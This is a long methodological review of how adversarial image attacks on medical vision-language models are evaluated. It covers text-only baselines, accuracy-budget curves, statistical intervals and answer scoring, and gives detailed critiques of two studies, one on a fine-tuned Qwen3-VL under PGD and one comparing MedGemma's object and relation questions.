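Chance can be too low a baseline because the wording of questions can contain clues to the answers. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and more on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The team also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA's training questions. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and the average radiologist on the held-out test.

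Perturbing an image can only affect a model that uses the image, so a model that learned to answer from the question alone would look perfectly robust to image attacks. Fine-tuning on a benchmark can teach a model to do this, so researchers need to measure text-only accuracy again after fine-tuning. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that a model trained on questions and answer options without images reached 87.8% on image questions from the AMBOSS study platform and 56.1% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. A model trained only on the options scored about 33–34%, so most of the clues were in the questions.

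Text-only accuracy can replace chance in the correction. If model A scored 45% without images, the images would contribute 45 of its 90 points of clean accuracy. The attack removes 62 points, so the model would do worse with perturbed images than with none.

Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroQA*, compared chance with image-free accuracy on several benchmarks. They defined image-free accuracy as the higher of two scores, one from Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and the other from always giving each question template's most common answer. On MedXpertQA's image questions, chance is 20% and image-free accuracy was 46.7%. On PathVQA's yes/no questions, chance is 50% and image-free accuracy was 63.3%. A weaker model may exploit fewer clues, so the right baseline is the attacked model's own accuracy without images. On their new test of brain MRI questions, the best general model scored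 47.5% with the scans, below the 49.4% available from common answers alone, so an attack would have little image-based accuracy to remove.

How researchers withhold the image also affects the baseline score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares real images with blank ones and with images shuffled between questions, using 100 questions from each benchmark. On VQA-RAD, a baseline model scored 54% with the real images, 44% with blank ones and 45% with shuffled ones. An attack that lowered that model's accuracy by 10 points would have erased roughly the whole gain from using the real images.

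A text-only test is even more useful for free-text answers, because models have no fixed list to guess from. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), several models correctly answered 11.5% to 33% of questions from VQA-RAD and SLAKE without images.

### Accuracy as the budget grows

A single budget gives one point on a curve. To draw the rest, a researcher can find the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail on each question. Scionis and colleagues define the curve as

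ρ(ε) = share of questions with d(x) > ε

where d(x) is the size of the smallest harmful perturbation that the attack found for image x. An initially wrong answer has d(x) = 0. Suppose the values for five questions are 0, 1, 1, 3 and 9 brightness levels. Accuracy is then 80% on clean images, 40% at a budget of one level, 20% at three and zero at nine.

The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, here 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 levels. This is also the average of the five values, and one unusually resistant question accounts for 1.8 of it. When models face the same attack, a larger area means a more robust model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the area to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack.

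The accuracy curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the attack budget. In *SmoothShift*, the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 76.4% on clean images, 36.3% at 2/255 and 30.3% at 4/255. A version with an adversarially trained vision encoder scored 68.5%, 59.4% and 50.0%. Joining each model's three points with straight lines gives an average accuracy from 0 to 4/255 of 44.8% for the ordinary model and 59.4% for the other.

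In 2019, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommended plotting accuracy against both the attack budget and the number of attack steps. Testing at a single budget can hide changes in ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all 10 ImageNet classifiers they compared moved by at least two places. Using the area under the accuracy-budget curve avoids choosing one budget, but the researcher still has to choose a range. If the range runs from 0 to 255 brightness levels, about 94% of it lies above 16 levels, so changes that people can easily see would dominate the result.

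### A curve that should not rise

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) shows how much these choices matter. The study ran untargeted PGD against two general-purpose models on 500 questions from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. The table gives accuracy (%), with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

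| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Share retained | Llama 3.2 Vision | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | | 42.8 | |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (7.0) | 92% | 36.2 (6.6) | 85% |
| 4/255 | 80.6 (6.8) | 92% | 32.4 (10.4) | 76% |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (8.4) | 90% | 33.0 (9.8) | 77% |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (10.6) | 88% | 36.2 (6.6) | 85% |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (20.0) | 77% | 37.4 (5.4) | 87% |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (36.0) | 59% | 31.4 (10.2) | 75% |

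The last Llama result uses a separate clean score of 41.6%, because the team restarted that run on a new random sample.

The researchers conclude that Llama was more robust in their set-up, since it lost at most 10.4 points while LLaVA lost up to 36.0. But LLaVA's largest drop occurred at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image, and Llama's occurred at 4/255. At 4/255 and 8/255, LLaVA lost fewer points and kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, and it was more accurate than Llama at every attack budget. Llama's clean score was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports. The researchers attribute this mainly to details such as prompt format and image processing, and such failures leave less accuracy for an attack to remove.

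The attack was probably weak. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does. At 128/255 an attacker could turn each photograph plain grey, yet LLaVA scored 67.4%. PGD ran for only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. At 4/255 on the same dataset, the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.3% in *SmoothShift* and 0.5% in *Robust-LLaVA*, compared with 80.6% for the 13B model here. Model size, question samples and scoring differ between the three tests, but attack strength is the most likely reason for most of the gap.

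### Controls and sample size

A random-noise control must match the attack in size. Many PGD perturbations move most pixel values close to the limit, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε moves them only half as far on average. Noise that shifts each value by exactly ε, up or down at random, is a closer match. If this noise lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 88%, the attack's calculated direction accounts for 60 of the 62 points lost under attack. If the attack keeps the best of many attempts, the control must also try many noise samples, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests at least 10,000 per image.

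Every model should be tested on the same questions and clean images, with white-box perturbations computed separately for each model. Attack success rates are harder to compare because each rate covers only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. A stronger model's set includes harder questions, which it may have answered with less confidence. Success rates should therefore be compared only on questions that both models initially answered correctly, so that the rates cover the same questions.

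Using the same images before and after an attack also makes the estimate of the drop in accuracy more precise. In the study by Fox and colleagues, LLaVA lost 7.0 points at 2/255, or 35 of 500 questions. If no wrong answers became right, the 95% margin of error on that drop is about 2.2 points. With different images for the clean and attacked tests, it would be about 4.5 points.

The usual formula for a confidence interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), can fail on small samples. When a model gets 0 of 30 questions right, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommend for right-or-wrong data, runs from 0% to 11% in that case. For model A's 28% accuracy under attack on 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 25.3% to 30.9%, which lies just above chance. With 28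 right answers out of 100, it would run from 20% to 37%, which is compatible with guessing.

These intervals assume that questions are independent. VQA-RAD has about 11 questions per image, and one perturbation may cause wrong answers to all of them, so the uncertainty can depend more on the number of images than on the number of questions.

### Scoring free-text answers

A program can check lettered answers directly, but free-text answers are harder to score. Token overlap counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, often as an F1 score, which balances the share of the answer's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the answer. If the reference is "left lower lobe", the answer "right lower lobe" scores 67% despite naming the wrong lung. "Enlarged heart" scores zero against "cardiomegaly", which means the same thing. An attack that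 changes one crucial word could therefore barely change the score, while a harmless rewording could look like a successful attack.

Fox and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any human answer, or if either text contained the other. Read literally, that rule would accept "unknown" when the reference is "no", because "unknown" contains "no". Such lenient matching can raise both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

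In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2025) argue for using a language model as a judge because word matching often misses an answer's meaning. Their judge compares each answer with the reference and gives it one to five stars. Stars allow partial credit, but calculating an attack success rate still requires a cut-off between right and wrong, and the rate depends on where that cut-off is set.

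Judges also make mistakes, which can distort the measured drop in accuracy. If a judge accepted 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, Model A's measured accuracy would be 86.0% on clean images and 30.2% under attack, shrinking the drop from 62.0 points to 55.8. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a small judge model agreed with two larger ones on 94.8% and 92.2% of 500 examples. That level of agreement is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but a drop of a few points could come from the judge. Models can also agree on wrong judgments, so human checks are valuable. For *RadImageNet-VQA*, two people reviewed the judge's decisions on 380 answers. In a robustness test, the reviewed sample should include answers to attacked images, since these may be vague or garbled in ways that ordinary answers are not.

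## Qwen3-VL fine-tuned on OmniMedVQA: from 95% to about 25%

The fall in accuracy from 95% to about 25% comes from one set of tests, which Pramana and colleagues published on 22 December 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model with about 4 billion parameters, on OmniMedVQA and then attacked it with PGD. They also attacked several models they had not fine-tuned, which lost far less accuracy. This appears to be strong evidence that fine-tuning made the model fragile, but its strength depends on the attack settings, the test samples and how the team divided the data.

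### The data and the models

The team used 88,995 image-question pairs, 71,333 for training and 17,662 for testing, from eight imaging types: CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, microscopy, dermoscopy (magnified images of skin), fundus photography (photographs of the back of the eye) and optical coherence tomography (OCT, cross-sectional images of the retina). MRI has 6,370 test questions and OCT only 848, but the reported overall accuracy is the plain average of the eight types, so one OCT question counts as much as seven or eight MRI questions. Weighting by the number of questions would change the main result little, lowering the fine-tuned models' accuracy under attack by one or two points.

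Pramana and colleagues fine-tuned two variants. The direct-answer variant started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, received only supervised fine-tuning, and outputs just its answer. The reasoning variant started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, received supervised fine-tuning and then 1,000 iterations of GRPO, and writes out its reasoning before answering. Because the two differ in starting weights, training, and written reasoning, a gap in their results would be hard to attribute to any one of these.

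Both variants used LoRA in the attention and feed-forward layers, with rank 64 for supervised fine-tuning and rank 128 for GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes over the training data. The 42.5 million trainable parameters at rank 64 reportedly make up 0.57% of the model, which implies a model of about 7.5 billion parameters, not 4 billion. The figures for rank 128 imply the same size. The team also worked with 7B and 8B models, so the appendix may describe one of those.

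It is also unclear whether the team trained one model on all eight imaging types or eight separate models. The training schedule lists 144 hours per imaging type and 1,152 hours for all eight, which suggests eight separate runs. But the appendix lists a 500-step warm-up (a period in which the learning rate rises gradually), and three passes over the 3,798 OCT training questions would take only about 89 steps at the stated batch size, so a separate OCT run would have ended before the warm-up did. If there were eight models, the 95% is their average, with each model tested only on the imaging type it was trained on.

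### Results

The table gives overall accuracy (%) for every model the team tested both with and without the attack, except the adversarially trained ones. "Untuned" means the team did not fine-tune the model on OmniMedVQA.

| Model | Clean | Under PGD | Drop (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, direct answer | 95.43 | 26.07 | 69.4 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned, reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 | 69.1 | 27% |
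| Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | 78.00 | 59.50 | 18.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 75.00 | 57.75 | 17.3 | 77% |
| MedGemma-4B, untuned | 68.75 | 54.38 | 14.4 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untuned | 63.50 | 52.50 | 11.0 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 61.50 | 52.63 | 8.9 | 86% |

The fine-tuned models lose more accuracy under attack than the untuned models and also end up less accurate. The larger drop alone would prove little, since the fine-tuned models had more accuracy to lose. Under attack, the fine-tuned direct-answer model scores 33 points below the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B and 26 points below the weakest untuned model. Taken at face value, fine-tuning caused that 33-point deficit while raising accuracy on clean images by 17 points.

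The results for separate imaging types make the starting score an even less likely explanation. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, both in percent.

| Imaging type | Fine-tuned, direct answer | Fine-tuned, reasoning | Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | MedGemma-4B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 95.2 → 21.3 | 96.9 → 23.3 | 80 → 53 | 53 → 33 |
| OCT | 99.3 → 33.9 | 93.8 → 24.7 | 72 → 69 | 76 → 59 |
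| Fundus photography | 94.0 → 32.9 | 90.6 → 20.0 | 87 → 70 | 79 → 69 |

On fundus photographs, the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B scores 87% and the fine-tuned reasoning model scores 90.6% before the attack, but under attack their scores are 50 points apart. The untuned model loses only 3 points on OCT and 2 on CT (from 58% to 56%), which are very small losses for an attack with full access to the model's weights.

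MedGemma was trained on millions of medical images before this test, yet it kept 79% of its accuracy, about the same share as the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B. So if training did cause the collapse, fine-tuning on this benchmark, or this way of fine-tuning, is a more likely cause than exposure to medical images. This evidence is weak, though, because it compares two models with different designs.

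Pramana and colleagues use the results mainly to argue that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee robustness. The fine-tuned models' scores are enough to support that. Showing that fine-tuning *caused* the fragility also requires the untuned models' scores on an equivalent test.

### Whether the models took the same test

All 80 scores for the untuned models (five models, eight imaging types, with and without the attack) are whole percentages, while the fine-tuned models' scores have decimals. With 848 OCT questions, unrounded scores would be very unlikely to all be whole percentages. The team may have rounded the scores, or it may have tested the untuned models on 100 questions per imaging type. If it used 100 questions, the 95% interval for the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B's ultrasound accuracy under attack would run from about 43% to 62%, and the margin of error on its overall 59.5% would be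 about 3.4 points.

The fine-tuned models' scores don't match the stated test set either. A model that answers 848 questions once can score 99.29% (842 right) or 99.41% (843 right), but not the reported 99.32%. The clean ultrasound and fundus scores of both fine-tuned models are impossible in the same way. There may be an innocent reason, such as averaging over several runs or leaving out some questions, but Pramana and colleagues don't give one.

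Sampling error of this size can't explain a gap of 33 points. Differences in prompts and answer extraction are more worrying because they can shift a score by a lot. *Med-R1* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used the open-access part of OmniMedVQA, with the same number of questions for each imaging type, and reported 54.24% for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against 63.50% in Pramana and colleagues' test. On OCT, the two scores were 56% and 76%. Even with only 100 questions, a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

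The clean results also list an older model, Qwen2-VL-2B, at 54.07% after supervised fine-tuning, in the same group as the 95.43%. The lower score matches a result from Lai and colleagues, who fine-tuned a separate model on each imaging type, tested every model on all eight types and averaged the scores. Most of that average comes from imaging types that each model was not trained on, so the gap between 54% and 95% is weak evidence about which model is better.

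### The missing attack settings

Pramana and colleagues describe the evaluation as a PGD attack on the image, but they give no perturbation budget, step size or number of steps. The appendix has settings only for the attack they used in adversarial training, which perturbs the model's input embeddings with a budget of 0.01, a step size of 0.002 and five steps.

Without the evaluation's attack settings, readers cannot tell whether the 26% resulted from a visible or an invisible change, or compare it with results from other studies. The evaluation may have used the same budget of 0.01 and five steps of 0.002. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget is about two and a half brightness levels, which is smaller than the common 4/255. The five steps add up to exactly 0.01, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, which leaves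 no steps for refining the perturbation afterwards. On embeddings, 0.01 does not correspond to a number of brightness levels.

The untuned scores suggest that Pramana and colleagues' attack was not very strong. It lowered the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 75.00% to 57.75%. Mei and colleagues attacked only the vision encoder, with a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, and lowered the same model's score from 73.3% to 57.0% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs. An attack that uses the gradient of the answer through the whole model would normally do more damage than one limited to the encoder, though the comparison is only a rough guide because the questions are different.

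This matters for the causal claim because a weak attack can show a gap between two models that a strong attack would not. Suppose an attack with 500 well-chosen steps would push the accuracy of both the untuned and the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to nearly zero. Fine-tuning would then have made harmful perturbations easier to find, but it would not have turned a robust model into a fragile one.

The attack may also have been better suited to the fine-tuned models. PGD raises the loss on a reference output, and the fine-tuned models had learned to answer in exactly the reference format, between special tags. Making that output less likely directly affects which answer they choose. An untuned model may word its answer differently, so the attack could make the reference wording less likely without changing the option the model chooses. Pramana and colleagues don't specify which tokens the loss covered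 for the untuned models.

Computing the perturbations on a fine-tuned model and reusing them on the others would create an even larger bias, because the others would look robust even if they weren't. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attacking a model directly lowered this score by 0.44 to 0.76, while showing the same perturbed image to a different model lowered it by at most 0.05. Pramana and colleagues' formula uses the gradients of the model under test, which is the right method, but it is written for their fine-tuned model, and they don't describe how they attacked the untuned ones.

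The results cover only PGD and omit the team's own robustness metric, the area under the accuracy-under-attack curve. That metric requires attacks at several budgets, which would have shown whether the fine-tuned model is worse at every budget or only at the one the team used. The results also lack a random-noise control.

### What a score near 25% means

Most OmniMedVQA questions have four options. Hu and colleagues put random guessing at 26.91% on the open-access part of the benchmark. Their figures for the five question types, weighted by the number of questions, average 25.3%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The fine-tuned models' accuracies of 26.07% and 25.14% are close to both estimates of chance. If chance is 26.9%, the direct-answer model lost all of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 36% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-4B and 34% for MedGemma.

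The simplest reading is that the attack wiped out the useful information in the image and left the model to guess. *RadImageNet-VQA* reports that accuracy on its four-option questions fell to 25% without the images. Those questions are about CT and MRI images from RadImageNet, which also supplies most of the OmniMedVQA questions used here. But the researchers chose the wrong options carefully to prevent guessing from the wording. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong options in OmniMedVQA, and a model that has seen 71,333 of its questions may have learned to spot them. If the fine-tuned model could score 50% without any image, a score of 26% would mean that the attack actively misled it. Pramana and colleagues report no test without images.

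The scores for individual imaging types don't look like pure guessing. Two models that guess at random on the same questions should get similar scores, but under attack the direct-answer and reasoning models scored 24.9% and 17.3% respectively on MRI, 32.9% and 20.0% on fundus photographs, and 25.0% and 34.7% on microscopy. The overall scores are close to chance partly because they average these results. Some of the spread could come from a model that keeps choosing the same letter, since its score would depend on how often that letter is right. Counting the letters each model chose before and after the attack would show whether this happened.

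A successful white-box attack should leave accuracy well below chance, so 25% is also suspiciously high. It suggests the attack was far from the worst case even for the fine-tuned models, so their worst-case accuracy at the same budget could be much lower.

A software fault, such as a perturbed image reaching the model at the wrong brightness scale, could also reduce a model to guessing. But it would have to affect the fine-tuned models without affecting the untuned ones or the team's adversarially trained versions, one of which scored 84.45% under attack. A simple fault is therefore unlikely, though still possible.

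### Shared images, patients and sources

A test set should contain images that are new to the model. Pramana and colleagues describe an 80-20 split and don't mention patients. Lai and colleagues count 82,059 images for 88,996 questions in the same data, so thousands of questions share an image with another question. If no image had more than two questions, a random split by question would leave about 2,200 test questions, or one in eight, with an image the model had seen in training. Pramana and colleagues may have avoided this. Their test set holds 19.8% of the questions instead of exactly 20%, and the share varies from 18.3% for OCT to 20.5% for CT, which could result from splitting by image or some other grouping.

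Splitting the data by image could still put the same patient in both the training and test sets. One CT or MRI examination produces many slices, and neighbouring slices can look almost identical. Going by Hu and colleagues' list of sources, RadImageNet supplied all the MRI and ultrasound questions and about seven in eight CT questions. OmniMedVQA uses about 4% of RadImageNet's 1.35 million images, which makes near-duplicates less common but doesn't exclude them. Abbasi and colleagues avoided the problem in their brain MRI benchmark by splitting the training and test sets by person rather than by question.

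Even if the training and test sets contain different patients, a model could learn the characteristics of a source, such as its image cropping, its scanner settings and the few diagnoses it contains. Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL-2B on one imaging type at a time from this benchmark. The models averaged 96.7% on the type they were trained on and 66.1% on the other seven. On ultrasound, the model trained on ultrasound scored 99.9%, while those trained on other types scored between 49% and 53%. Some of that gap comes from real knowledge of how to read ultrasound, but all the ultrasound questions come from a single collection, so the test can't distinguish that knowledge from familiarity with the collection.

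Other researchers are also cautious about high OmniMedVQA scores. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the 75.1% score of the medical VLM HuatuoGPT-Vision to training data that largely overlaps with the benchmark's sources. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) leaves out four COVID-19 subsets because some of their images may come from published papers, which a model could have seen in training. Three of those subsets supply nearly a quarter of the X-ray questions in the open-access data. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, models struggled to name specific diseases even after fine-tuning on images from the same collection. This suggests that 95% on OmniMedVQA reflects easy questions more than diagnostic skill.

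Overlap of this kind would inflate the 95% and therefore the size of the drop. It wouldn't directly explain why the fine-tuned models score so far below the untuned one under attack, since familiar images should, if anything, help there too. So the low final score is the part of the result that most needs checking.

### What a decisive rerun would need

A rerun should test one checkpoint, such as Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on the same questions before and after fine-tuning. The training and test sets should share no patients, and a second test set should come from collections the model never trained on. Both versions need the same prompt and answer extraction, which *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* used for all its models. Scoring the probabilities of the option letters as well would show how much of any gap comes from answer format.

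The attack should change the image itself, with a stated budget in brightness levels, and should target the option letter so that it acts on both versions equally. Its gradient has to pass through an accurate copy of the model's image processing. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the copy for Molmo, one of four model families, did not exactly match the official software, which weakened the attack. The mismatch affected the search for perturbations but not the reported scores, because the researchers recomputed every final score with the official software. A rerun should also recompute its final scores with the official software.

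The test should cover several budgets, perhaps 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, with at least 100 steps and a check that more steps don't lower accuracy further. Each question needs an untargeted attack, a targeted attack for each wrong option, random noise of the same size and a run with no image. For 1,000 four-option questions at one budget, 100-step attacks would take about 400,000 gradient calculations per model. Three passes over Pramana and colleagues' training set process about 214,000 examples, so the test would take roughly twice as much compute as the supervised fine-tuning did. That is a lot, but feasible with the 16 high-end graphics processors they had.

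To find out whether the *medical* content matters, the researchers would also need to fine-tune the same checkpoint on an equally large set of non-medical questions in the same format, and repeat each kind of fine-tuning with several random seeds. If the medical and non-medical versions became equally fragile, the cause would be fine-tuning in general. Testing checkpoints saved during training, as well as before and after it, would show whether accuracy under attack falls while the model is still learning to answer new questions, or only later, when clean accuracy has levelled off and the model is mostly fitting its training set more closely.

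## MedGemma on object questions and relation questions

In November 2026, Banerjee and Saifuddin tested whether attacks harm some of a model's abilities more than others. They compared object questions, which ask what is in an image, with relation questions, which ask where something is or how things are arranged. On chest X-rays, the 27-billion-parameter multimodal version of MedGemma lost more accuracy on relation questions than on object questions.

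The medical example comes from ReXVQA. The object question asks which tube or line is visible near the superior vena cava, a large vein that carries blood to the heart. MedGemma correctly answers "central venous catheter" before and after the attack. The relation question asks where the opacification (an abnormally white area) is. MedGemma correctly answers "left lung base" on the clean image but incorrectly answers "right lung base" on the perturbed one.

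The object question partly gives away its answer, since doctors usually place the tip of a central venous catheter in or near that vein. Nothing in the relation question hints at left or right. The model may therefore have kept its catheter answer because it hardly needed the image, and this could also affect the wider comparison.

### The models, the questions and the attack

The study covers six models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, are general-purpose. MedGemma is the only medical model. The other three, TeCoA, FARE and SLADE, are versions of LLaVA whose vision encoders were trained to resist adversarial images. MedGemma answered only the medical questions, while the other five models answered all four question sets.

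| Question set | Questions | Object group | Relation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (everyday photographs) | 77,198 | Objects | Relations between objects |
| Spatial-MM (spatial reasoning) | 1,576 | One object | Two objects |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 34,863 | Whether a finding is present or absent | Location and geometry |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 2,000 | "Understanding": mainly medical knowledge | "Reasoning": more complex problems |

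Only GQA came with a split into object and relation questions. For the other datasets, Banerjee and Saifuddin used existing categories as substitutes. These substitutes are reasonable for ReXVQA, although locating one finding in a lung is simpler than relating two objects. MedXpertQA's categories have little to do with objects and relations, so its results can't support a claim about spatial ability.

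The attack used PGD on the vision encoder's features, so one perturbation works for both object and relation questions about an image. It had a budget of 4/255 and took ten steps of 1/255. A second version used an L2 budget of (4/255)√D, where D is the number of values in the model's input.

With this choice, the L2 budget allows every perturbation that the per-pixel budget allows and many more, so a well-run L2 attack should do at least as much damage. Yet Gemma-4's accuracy on ReXVQA fell to 17.4% under the per-pixel attack and only to 54.8% under the L2 attack. The L2 search clearly missed harmful perturbations within its budget. Ten steps is also few for the per-pixel attack, and neither attack targeted the answer itself, so all the attacked scores are probably well above the worst case.

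### The ratio and the gap

Banerjee and Saifuddin first calculate the drop in accuracy for each group, ΔObj and ΔRel, and then compare the drops in two ways:

ρ = ΔRel / ΔObj

G = ΔRel − ΔObj

They call ρ the capability disparity ratio and G the capability disparity gap. If both groups lose accuracy and the attack harms relation questions more, ρ is above 1 and G is above 0.

Under the per-pixel attack on ReXVQA, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 87.61% to 76.69% on object questions, a drop of 10.92 points. On relation questions it fell from 78.69% to 64.62%, a drop of 14.07 points. The drop on relation questions was 3.15 points larger, or 1.29 times the drop on object questions.

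The ratio becomes unstable when the object drop is small. Under the L2 attack on MedXpertQA, MedGemma lost 0.18 points on understanding questions and 1.66 on reasoning questions, which gives a ratio of 9.2. The published percentages fit 554 understanding questions, so 0.18 points is one question. One more wrong answer in that group would have halved the ratio to 4.6, and one fewer would have left it undefined. In either case, the gap between the two drops would have changed by only 0.18 points, from 1.48 to 1.30 or 1.66. The ratio can also turn negative when one group's accuracy rises.

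### MedGemma's results

The table gives MedGemma's accuracy (%) on both medical sets.

| Question set | Group | Clean | Per-pixel attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVQA | Object | 87.61 | 76.69 | 80.02 |
| ReXVQA | Relation | 78.69 | 64.62 | 68.62 |
| ReXVQA | All questions | 85.92 | 74.13 | 72.28 |
| MedXpertQA | Understanding | 28.70 | 27.44 | 28.52 |
| MedXpertQA | Reasoning | 26.21 | 24.69 | 24.55 |
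| MedXpertQA | All questions | 26.90 | 25.45 | 25.65 |

On ReXVQA, MedGemma lost more accuracy on relation questions than on object questions under both attacks, even though its accuracy on them was lower to begin with. The difference is larger after correcting for random guessing, which scores 25%. The per-pixel attack removed 17% of MedGemma's above-chance accuracy on object questions and 26% on relation questions.

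Banerjee and Saifuddin give no confidence interval for these results. *ReXVQA* lists 2,547 location and geometry questions in its public test set, and 29,447 on presence and absence. With about 2,500 relation questions, the margin of error on the gap is probably around 2 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.15 points. The exact number of relation questions is uncertain because the public test set has 40,826 questions and the study used 34,863, but it describes excluding only 26, which had too many images.

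ReXVQA's overall score also includes questions that belong to neither group. Under the L2 attack, overall accuracy fell by 13.64 points, more than accuracy on object questions (7.59) or relation questions (10.07). Unless there is a misprint, accuracy on some other group must have fallen even more. That group is probably differential diagnosis, where the model chooses among possible causes of a finding. These questions make up 21% of *ReXVQA*'s test set. If the study kept roughly that share, accuracy on them fell by about 35 points. That would be a more serious clinical weakness than the one the study was designed to measure, but the study doesn't report a separate score for these questions.

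The MedXpertQA results are weak evidence about attacks on images, because the questions contain a lot of text, such as symptoms and test results, and Banerjee and Saifuddin found that models scored almost as well without the images. The per-pixel attack reduced MedGemma's correct answers by a net 29 out of 2,000, seven on understanding questions and 22 on reasoning questions. Accuracy fell 0.26 points more on reasoning questions than on understanding questions, a difference far too small to interpret.

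The prompt may have lowered the clean scores as well. It required MedGemma and Gemma-4 to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and Gemma-4 scored 37.75% on MedXpertQA. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 58.1% for the same model when it writes out its reasoning and receives images at the highest resolution. An attack might do more or less damage under those conditions.

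### Where the pattern fails

The next table gives the gap G in percentage points under the per-pixel attack. Positive numbers mean that the relation group lost more accuracy.

| Model | GQA | Spatial-MM | ReXVQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.72 | −3.85 | −6.43 | −2.01 |
| Gemma-4 | 7.38 | 1.65 | −7.90 | −6.58 |
| MedGemma | not tested | not tested | 3.15 | 0.26 |
| SLADE | 0.16 | −2.65 | 4.47 | −0.61 |
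| TeCoA | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| FARE | 0.54 | −2.95 | −2.36 | 0.96 |

On GQA, the gap is positive for every model under both attacks. On the other three sets, it is positive in only 14 of 34 comparisons across the two attacks. On Spatial-MM, LLaVA lost 5.37 points on one-object questions and 1.52 on two-object questions under the per-pixel attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin describe it as losing more on two-object questions, which is true only under the L2 attack, where the gap is 0.16 points.

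Some of the exceptions are weak evidence. LLaVA and its defended versions scored between about 18% and 21% on MedXpertQA's clean images, where guessing would score 20%, so they had no measurable ability to lose. Spatial-MM has only about 500 one-object questions, so gaps of two or three points there could be due to chance.

Gemma-4 on ReXVQA is the largest exception under the per-pixel attack, and it has a different explanation. Its accuracy fell from 77.64% to 17.49% on object questions and from 70.02% to 17.77% on relation questions. Both groups ended at almost the same accuracy, so the gap of −7.90 points between the two drops comes almost entirely from the object questions starting 7.62 points higher. Accuracy fell too far on both groups for this result to be useful in comparing the two abilities.

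A score of 17% is also below the 25% expected from guessing, although the attack didn't steer the model towards wrong answers. This is possibly because Gemma-4 often failed to give a valid letter. If 30% of its answers were unusable and the rest were guesses, it would score 17.5%. Counting invalid answers separately would show whether this explains the low score.

### Noise, crowded images and hard questions

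As a control, Banerjee and Saifuddin added Gaussian noise to the GQA images, with a standard deviation of two brightness levels and a limit of four. The noise changed accuracy by at most 0.24 points for any model or group, while PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 15.71 points on object questions and 21.43 on relation questions. The noise was smaller on average than a typical PGD perturbation, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The test didn't include MedGemma or any medical images, so there is no noise control for MedGemma's losses on X-rays.

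Relation questions might also come from more crowded photographs, which could be easier to attack. Banerjee and Saifuddin therefore selected 637 GQA images that each had equal numbers of object and relation questions, 2,378 questions in all. On this subset, the per-pixel attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 85.45% to 71.74% on object questions and from 56.77% to 37.51% on relation questions. The drop was 5.55 points larger for relation questions, close to the 5.72-point difference on the full set.

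The uncertainty in the gap was estimated with 10,000 bootstrap rounds. Each round drew 637 images at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the selected questions for each image and recalculated the gap. Sampling whole images keeps related answers together. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.25 to 9.68 points for the per-pixel attack and from 0.67 to 7.08 points for the L2 attack, where the gap was 3.87 points.

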